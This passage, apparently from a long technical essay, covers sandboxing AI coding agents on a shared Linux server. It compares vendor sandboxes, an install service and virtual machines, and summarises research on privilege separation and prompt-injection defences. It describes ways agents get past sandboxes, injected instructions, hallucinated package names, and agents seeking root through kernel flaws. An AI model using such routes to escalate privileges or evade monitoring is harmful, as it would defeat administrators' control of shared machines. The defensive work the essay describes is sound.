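| Installing a Python or JavaScript version | Works | Quota and network rules |

The last two are the same methods that people on the server can use without root, and they give the agent no new power over the machine.

### Why a setuid helper fails inside agent sandboxes

The design uses a service because a setuid helper wouldn't work in many agent sandboxes. When Claude Code or Codex sandboxes a shell command on Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which builds the sandbox from user namespaces. According to its documentation, bubblewrap sets no_new_privs to turn off setuid programs. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex also applies this setting, along with a seccomp filter that blocks chosen requests to the kernel.

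Developers of such sandboxes have little choice but to set no_new_privs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, the kernel lets ordinary users install a filter only if the flag is set, because the filter stays active in every program the process starts and can change how those programs behave.

An install helper or sudo started inside either sandbox runs as user 1050 and can't become root, but only while the sandbox is on. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Claude Code's has to be enabled. Even then, if bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless it is configured to stop. *Sandbox threat model*, from the smaller project Codewhale, describes a full-access mode that leaves no_new_privs off so that sudo keeps working. An administrator can test her server by having the agent run the helper or sudo. Typing the command herself at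 Claude Code's shell prompt isn't a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

The no_new_privs flag doesn't stop an install service from working, but the sandbox may block connections to it. In Claude Code on Linux, sandboxed commands have a private localhost, so they can't connect directly to a network port on the server. They can connect to a Unix socket unless the administrator has installed an optional seccomp filter that blocks such sockets. The filter is worth having because other sockets on the machine may give a program root access. But a seccomp filter can't check which path a program is connecting to, so allowing connections to the install service may mean allowing them to every Unix socket.

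Claude Code offers a way around this because it can start local MCP servers, programs that provide extra tools to a model, outside the sandbox. The administrator could supply a server with one tool that passes a package name to the install service. The server would run as user 1050, so the service would still identify the account correctly, and shell commands would have no access to Unix sockets. Codex's optional network proxy instead has a list of permitted Unix sockets, which is empty by default.

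Claude Code's sandbox works only if the administrator has installed bubblewrap, while Codex can fall back on its bundled copy. On Ubuntu 24.04, the administrator may also have to load a security profile that lets bubblewrap create user namespaces, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

### pip, npm and invented package names

The install service doesn't control pip and npm, the usual package managers for Python and JavaScript. They can install without root into a directory the user owns. Packages can run code during installation, and that code runs as user 1050. It can't take over the server without some further flaw, but it can change the agent's copy of the project and use the agent's keys.

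Invented package names are more dangerous on the public Python and JavaScript registries than with APT, because anyone can publish there. An attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one and wait for an agent to install it. Outsiders can't add a package to Debian's repository, so a wrong name with APT usually just produces an error.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this could happen in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The samples contained more than 205,000 different invented names. The researchers then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases, so an attacker can predict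 many of them.

The models in that study are now old, and current ones may invent fewer package names. An agent can also correct itself when pip reports that a package doesn't exist. But once an attacker has registered the name, pip installs the attacker's package without an error.

Network rules can limit this, though not very precisely. Codex's default sandbox gives commands no network access. Claude Code starts with an empty list of permitted domains and sends traffic through a proxy that checks each hostname. By default the proxy doesn't look inside encrypted connections, so it can allow or block the whole Python registry but not individual packages. If users turn on network access in Codex just to make pip work, without also turning on the separate network proxy, commands can connect to any address.

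To control which packages can be installed, the administrator needs a filtered registry, her own server that passes on only approved packages. She then blocks the public registries and permits only this server. If the server is on a private network, Claude Code connects to it once its name is on the allowlist. Codex blocks a name that leads to a private address even if the name is on the allowlist, so the administrator has to add the exact address or loosen a setting.

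She can also set the rule for the whole account, because Linux's firewall can match traffic by user ID. User 1050 might then reach only the model provider, the filtered registry and the project's code server. The rule also covers programs that Claude Code starts outside its sandbox. Wiesen also needed a per-account rule on Windows. His first design blocked the network by changing settings that most programs respect but any program could ignore. Windows Firewall couldn't single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's own account, so Codex now runs them under separate accounts.

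Before the agent starts, the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex runs a setup phase that has network access and installs the packages the user specified. It then removes any secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user allows network access. An offline agent can't download a package whose name it invented, but it also can't fetch a library that the user forgot.

### Agent accounts and sandboxes in 2025 and 2026

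Microsoft has built agent accounts into Windows, though so far only as a preview. In Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), an agent gets a separate standard account and a contained workspace. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, the workspace is a separate Windows session, which uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone on the machine, according to Microsoft's text as reproduced on a forum in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*.

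Windows Latest (2025) reports that access control lists keep the agent account within the permissions of the user who enabled it. Those permissions could still be broad, so the protection depends on which folders the agent may open. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announces an early preview of Execution Containers, which let developers declare an agent's limits and have Windows enforce them.

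Codex creates two accounts on Windows, and the firewall blocks one of them from the network. OpenAI calls this the preferred mode, though setting it up requires administrator rights. Codex is supposed to read whatever its user can read, so the setup also gives these accounts read access to folders such as the user's profile. They can't write outside the permitted folders, but they may be able to read keys stored outside them. The agent account on the Linux server has stricter limits on reading but is less convenient, because the owner has to give it a copy of everything it needs.

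| Arrangement | What restricts the agent | What it can still read by default | System packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent account | A standard account and a separate session | At most what its user can read | Need an administrator |
| Codex on Windows | Separate accounts, write limits and firewall rules | Most of what its user can read | Need an administrator |
| Claude Code's sandbox on Linux | bubblewrap, around shell commands only | Nearly all files that its user can read | Not from inside the sandbox |
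| Codex's sandbox on Linux | bubblewrap and a seccomp filter | Most files that its user can read | Not from inside the sandbox |
| The agent account with an install service | File permissions, quotas and the service's limits | Its own files and public ones | From the list, or with approval |
| A disposable virtual machine | A separate kernel | Whatever its user puts there | Any, as root |

On Linux, the account and the vendors' sandboxes work well together. Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers run outside its sandbox, but user 1050's permissions still restrict them. The sandbox stops shell commands from writing to most of the account's own directories, although by default the commands can still read them. It also makes setuid programs useless to an attacker.

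### The case for a disposable virtual machine

An agent that only writes and tests code doesn't need an install service. Its owner can start a virtual machine, copy the project into it, and let the agent install anything as root. When the task is finished, she copies the changes out and deletes the machine. Nobody has to maintain an allowlist, and if the agent breaks the bootloader, the damage is limited to the virtual machine.

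Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the options it compares. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends isolated computers such as virtual machines. Anthropic uses virtual machines for its own cloud sessions and, according to Willison, for Claude Cowork, another of its agent products. An attacker who has gained root inside a virtual machine still needs a flaw in the virtualisation software to reach the server. An attacker who controls an agent's account on the server may need only a flaw in the shared kernel or in any setuid program the account can start.

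Deleting the machine also removes anything an attacker left behind. An agent that has followed a malicious instruction might change a startup file or its own settings, which would affect the next session. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues propose creating each agent for one task and discarding it afterwards. The agent still shouldn't run as root, because Claude Code won't start as root with its permission prompts switched off. It can run as an ordinary user with sudo inside the virtual machine.

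A virtual machine doesn't protect what the owner puts into it. The agent can damage a project directory that the machine shares with the server, and if it has network access, it can leak any file it can read. The rules about keys and networks therefore still apply, and the owner still needs the filtered registry if she will run the finished program herself.

Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, for Codex because the agent needs the user's actual project, tools and environment, and because Windows Home doesn't include Sandbox. On the forty-account server, memory may be the bigger obstacle. If every user ran one virtual machine with 4 GB of memory, the machines would take up 160 GB.

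For most coding work, the virtual machine is still the better choice where the hardware allows it. The install service is for agents that have to work on the server itself, for example because they need a dataset too large to copy or because they maintain the server. An agent that maintains the server will also need permissions that the install service doesn't provide, such as permission to restart a service, and the administrator should grant each of those separately instead of giving the agent sudo.

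## How well does such an account hold an AI agent?

No one seems to have published a test of an install service against an AI agent. The closest work is *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), which ran 313 test cases against a similar set of checks placed between an agent and the operating system.

### Four roles and an approval for exact bytes

Separation of duties means that nobody can both propose and approve a sensitive action. Jing's system has four roles:

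1. The planner drafts an action.
2. The policy gate, a program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, it refuses.
3. The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. The auditor regularly reviews the log and reports anything unresolved.

An action can reach the gate as an ordinary command or as a structured request made up of an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. The gate can check a structured request without interpreting shell syntax. The install service restricts requests further, allowing only installation, with a package name as the only argument.

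When the gate approves a script, it records a checksum of the file's exact bytes. The executor computes the checksum again just before running the script and refuses to run it if the checksum has changed. Each approval also works only once. The install service should likewise accept each of the administrator's approvals, such as the one for request 17, only once. Otherwise the agent could use an old approval to reinstall a package after she had removed it.

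Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker, or that somebody controls it through prompt injection. The agent can send anything, but it can't change the gate, the rules or the log.

### What got through

The benchmark has 54 legitimate actions, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 disguised attacks. A disguised attack might spell a forbidden path in an unusual way or delete a file through Python instead of the shell. Another 31 cases tamper with approvals or reuse them, and 32 break part of the system to test whether it then refuses. The main result covers 117 of the disguised attacks, because PowerShell, the Windows command shell that Jing used, rejects the other five as unknown commands.

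| Configuration | Attacks that got through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 of 117 | 98.3% |
| A gate that examines the command's text | 51 of 117 | 43.6% |
| The full system without a sandbox | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| The full system in an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% |

The last step matters most for the agent's account. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the gate had let through. A gate that reads commands has to recognise every way of writing a path, while the operating system checks the file that a program tries to open. On the Linux server, user 1050's file permissions and the agent's sandbox provide this check, and they probably contribute more to security than any filter on the agent's commands would.

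The checksum had no effect on these 117 attacks, but with it the system blocked 90.3% of tampering attempts, up from 61.3%.

Jing also tested whether instructions alone would be enough. It told three models to require approval for dangerous actions, then had them judge a sample of the cases. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These figures, like the gate's results, count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that the agent would approve its own request. That assumption is too harsh for the install service, where the agent can't answer on the administrator's behalf.

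The full system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 legitimate actions, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of writable directories was narrower than the gate's. An administrator who combines an account with a vendor's sandbox can easily create the same mismatch.

### Four defects that design review had missed

Running the benchmark revealed four defects in Jing's own code:

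- A programming error made two kinds of structured request always fail. This looked like strictness, so the totals didn't reveal it.
- The log lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once, about 10% with two writers and 31% with eight.
- The gate at first checked only the request and not the script. In two of seven tests, a script that changed after approval deleted a decoy file.
- An approval could be used a second time.

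The second defect could affect the install service, because systemd starts a separate copy for each connection and all the copies write to the same log. Jing fixed it with a file lock, which made each write about 4.5 times slower, but an install service writes so few entries that nobody would notice the delay. The third defect resembles Pack2TheRoot, where PackageKit also ran something other than what it had approved.

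### How far Jing's numbers can be trusted

Jing is an independent researcher who ran everything on one Windows 11 machine, so the rates don't carry over to Linux. The 7.7% also comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 tested it, and five of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect.

The two rates agree partly by coincidence. The model predicted that five of the 94 attacks would succeed, and five did, but none were the ones it had predicted. Three of the five that succeeded deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and scratch files the agent had created confused the result of a fourth. The fifth was a real escape, possible because the sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace.

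The sandbox's overall effect is better established. Jing ran 88 attacks both with and without it. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that otherwise succeeded, and no attack succeeded only when it was on.

Jing left supply-chain attacks out of the study, so the results don't apply to the danger Benson described, a flawed or malicious package whose scripts run as root after a proper approval.

### Rules for an agent's tools

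Most other work restricts tools, the functions that the surrounding program lets the model call, such as reading an email or making a payment. Agents may need such limits even when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that borrows from SELinux. SEAgent labels every tool with attributes such as how sensitive its effects are and whether its output comes from an unchecked outside source. It graphs how information flows during a task and checks the graph against a set of rules. One rule blocks a sensitive tool that writes or executes if unchecked outside content has flowed towards it. The wording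 of a malicious instruction makes no difference, because the rule is based only on where the information came from.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. These affected 5.13% of the tasks with three or more tools and none of those with fewer.

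These results depend on correct labels and trustworthy tools. SEAgent also permits any action that no rule matches, whereas an allowlist would refuse it. The results also provide little evidence about coding agents, which routinely read a page of documentation and then run a command. The rule above would block much of that work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate policy for each task. For example, a user might ask an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests.

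1. A model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. It permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The new policy allows more than the old one, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent accepts it automatically.
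4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for it and proposes adding the tool that sends email, that would be another expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Progent uses a solver (a program that decides logical formulas), rather than a model, to check whether a policy change is an expansion. It accepts a change from policy $P$ to $P'$ automatically only if $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, where $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows.

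With GPT-4o, now an old model, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every policy expansion was approved. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so there was little to review. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes writing them.

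| System | What it restricts | Successful attacks, without and with it | Legitimate work refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | Commands and file operations on Windows | 98.3% and 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Ji and colleagues | Tool calls | 39.14% and 0% | Up to 5.13% |
| Shi and colleagues | Tool calls | 39.9% and 1.0% | No separate figure, but little effect on completed tasks |

The table isn't a ranking, because Jing's attacks differ completely from AgentDojo's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring wrong refusals, the burden on users and the quality of the audit record, as well as the attacks stopped.

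Only Jing's results concern operating-system privileges. A coding agent with a tool for running shell commands can compile and start a program, which then makes its own requests to the kernel. Rules for tools apply to the command that started the program, not to what the program does afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system of this type. It states that the system is not a kernel sandbox and recommends containers or small virtual machines for stronger isolation.

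### Ten attempts at 7.7%

A file permission gives the same answer however often the agent tries. A 7.7% success rate is a different kind of protection. If every attempt had that chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1-(1-0.077)^{10}\approx 0.55$$

or about 55%. The 95% confidence interval for Jing's rate runs from 4.1% to 14.0%, which gives anything from 34% to 78%. Even at Progent's 1.0%, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

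Real attempts aren't independent. Jing's gate follows fixed rules, so repeating an attack under the same conditions gives the same result. The 7.7% is the share of listed attacks that got through, nine in all, and an attacker who already knows one of them doesn't need ten attempts. Similar attacks also tend to fail together, so trying ten spellings of the same forbidden path may be little more likely to succeed than trying one. On the other hand, an agent reads the error messages and can use them to choose its next attempt.

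If a model does the checking, repeating the same attempt can help an attacker, because the model may answer differently the next time. Jing asked each model about every case five times, using the settings that make its answers most consistent. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

Refused attempts do warn the administrator. If the system suspended the agent after its third refusal, the chance of a success before then would be about 21%, again assuming independent attempts. But a system that wrongly refuses 11.1% of legitimate actions would also suspend an honest agent after an average of about 27 such actions. An install service can probably set a stricter limit for malformed names and attempts to pass options, because an honest agent has little reason to send them, but it shouldn't count a plausible name that isn't on the list as an attack.

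### Ten ways to root in 2026

User 1050 can also ignore the install service and attack the machine directly. Programs that the agent compiles run on the kernel that all forty accounts share, and a local privilege escalation vulnerability in that kernel gives the agent root without installing any package.

At least ten such flaws in common distributions became public in 2026 by the end of November: the PackageKit flaw, the two in snap-confine, and seven in the kernel. There may be more, because this count includes only flaws that got press coverage and that somebody had shown could lead to root. On 27 November, *Linux users beware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported NFS2ROOT, a 12-year-old memory error that would be the eleventh if an attacker needs a local account to use it.

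| Kernel flaw | Fix in the main kernel | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | 5 February | Public in April, and again on 8 June |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | 1 April | In use by attackers by May |
| Dirty Frag | None when it became public in May | Public before any patch |
| CVE-2026-46333 | 14 May, three days after the report | Public by 20 May |
| CVE-2026-80521 | 6 August | Public on 22 September |
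| Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242) | Released, date unclear | Written by its discoverers for a Google reward programme |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | None by 26 October | Public before any patch |

The fastest patch therefore took three days, and at least one flaw had no patch when its exploit came out. A fix in the main kernel also doesn't protect a server until the distribution has packaged it and the administrator has installed it and restarted the machine. CVE-2026-23111 was caused by a single stray character, according to The Hacker News (2026), and it also allowed an escape from containers. A public exploit could still work two months after the fix on machines that had missed the update.

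Closing one route to a flaw may not be enough. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) explains that Dirty Frag combines two flaws. The first requires a user namespace, which Ubuntu blocks. The second needs no user namespace, but it requires a kernel module that Ubuntu loads by default and many other distributions leave out. Together, they gave attackers root access on Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat's distribution and others.

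The patch for Dirty Frag apparently introduced another flaw, ZDI-CAN-33367, according to Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public*. The article also reports that the security company TuxCare used the public exploit to get root on AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. On 26 October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that the flaw was one of six that became public before their fixes.

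### CVE-2026-80521 and the container boundary

Putting the agent in a container may not solve this. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a flaw that let an unprivileged process in a container become root on the host.

The flaw is in the kernel's code for Unix sockets, which programs can use to pass each other open files. Sockets can refer to each other in a circle, so the kernel regularly looks for groups that no program uses any more and frees their memory. A new reference could become visible to this cleanup too early. If another process closed sockets at that moment, the kernel freed part of a group but kept a pointer to it. The next cleanup followed that pointer into memory that no longer belonged to the socket, which an attacker could exploit to take control.

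A container uses the host's kernel, and standard container settings allow Unix sockets because ordinary programs need them. The security company DepthFirst published its exploit for Ubuntu 26.04 on 22 September, 47 days after the fix in the main kernel. A day later, Ubuntu still listed its main kernel packages for 26.04 and 24.04 as vulnerable, so an administrator who had installed every available update was still exposed to a working, public exploit. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks that used it.

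Giving an agent only its own account adds no protection, since the attack requires only local access and low privileges. Claude Code's optional filter against Unix sockets might have kept the agent's commands from reaching the flawed code. This is another reason to use the filter and let the agent reach the install service through an MCP server.

### What a capable agent could do on the shared server

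An agent that can download an exploit doesn't have to discover a flaw itself, and even a small model can learn to look for ways to become root. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter model trained to do this became root in 112 of 120 runs on deliberately misconfigured test machines. The kernel flaws above are harder to exploit than those misconfigurations.

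Larger models find kernel flaws too, though not reliably. According to SC Media's *'Bad Epoll' vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android*, Anthropic's model Mythos had identified a related flaw in the same part of the kernel but missed Bad Epoll, which a researcher then found by hand. The attack must hit a gap of six processor instructions, yet the exploit works reliably, even from inside Chrome's sandbox. Google paid the researchers, who belong to a team at Seoul National University, $92,337, according to gHale (2026), in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*.

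The account and the allowlist protect well against mistakes, and they also stop an injected instruction that only asks for a package. They are much weaker against an agent trying to get root, or one that unknowingly runs an attacker's program. This doesn't mean an ordinary coding agent will attack the server because a library is missing, but the administrator should decide whether to grant the account as if she were giving it to a stranger who can program.

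### What patching, a virtual machine and monitoring add

Installing patches quickly removes the known flaws, which are the easiest for an agent to exploit. The administrator can have updates installed every night, but a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, which would interrupt any work that the forty users may have running. She should schedule restarts in advance and be ready to bring one forward when somebody publishes an exploit. If there is no patch yet, she can sometimes switch off the affected part of the kernel. The advice for Dirty Frag was to block three kernel modules, which is easy on a server that doesn't use them.

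Patching can't help before a fix exists, and this is true of network flaws as well as local ones. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October, Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fix for a network flaw that Anthropic says it had exploited to run commands as root.

An agent that used CVE-2026-80521 inside a virtual machine would become root only there. To reach the server, it would need a second flaw that worked at the same time. Linux Magazine mentions PwnEscape, a 2026 flaw in KVM, Linux's own virtualisation system, that let a guest escape to the host.

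If a full virtual machine takes too much memory, there are options between it and an ordinary user account. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that confines agent code with the shared kernel's own restrictions, and compares it with gVisor and Firecracker. gVisor puts a substitute kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the agent and the real kernel. Firecracker runs very small virtual machines.

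Monitoring can shorten an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. The most useful alarm on the shared server is for any root process descended from one of user 1050's processes. User 1050 has no sudo rules, so such a process has few legitimate causes, and the administrator can list the setuid programs the account needs. The alarm has to go to another machine at once, because an agent with root can edit the server's logs, and the Dirty Frag exploit needed only a single command.

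If the agent was running in a virtual machine, she can delete the machine and replace the keys that were in it. If it was running on the shared server, she can no longer trust anything there, so she has to reinstall the system and ask forty people to change their passwords and keys.
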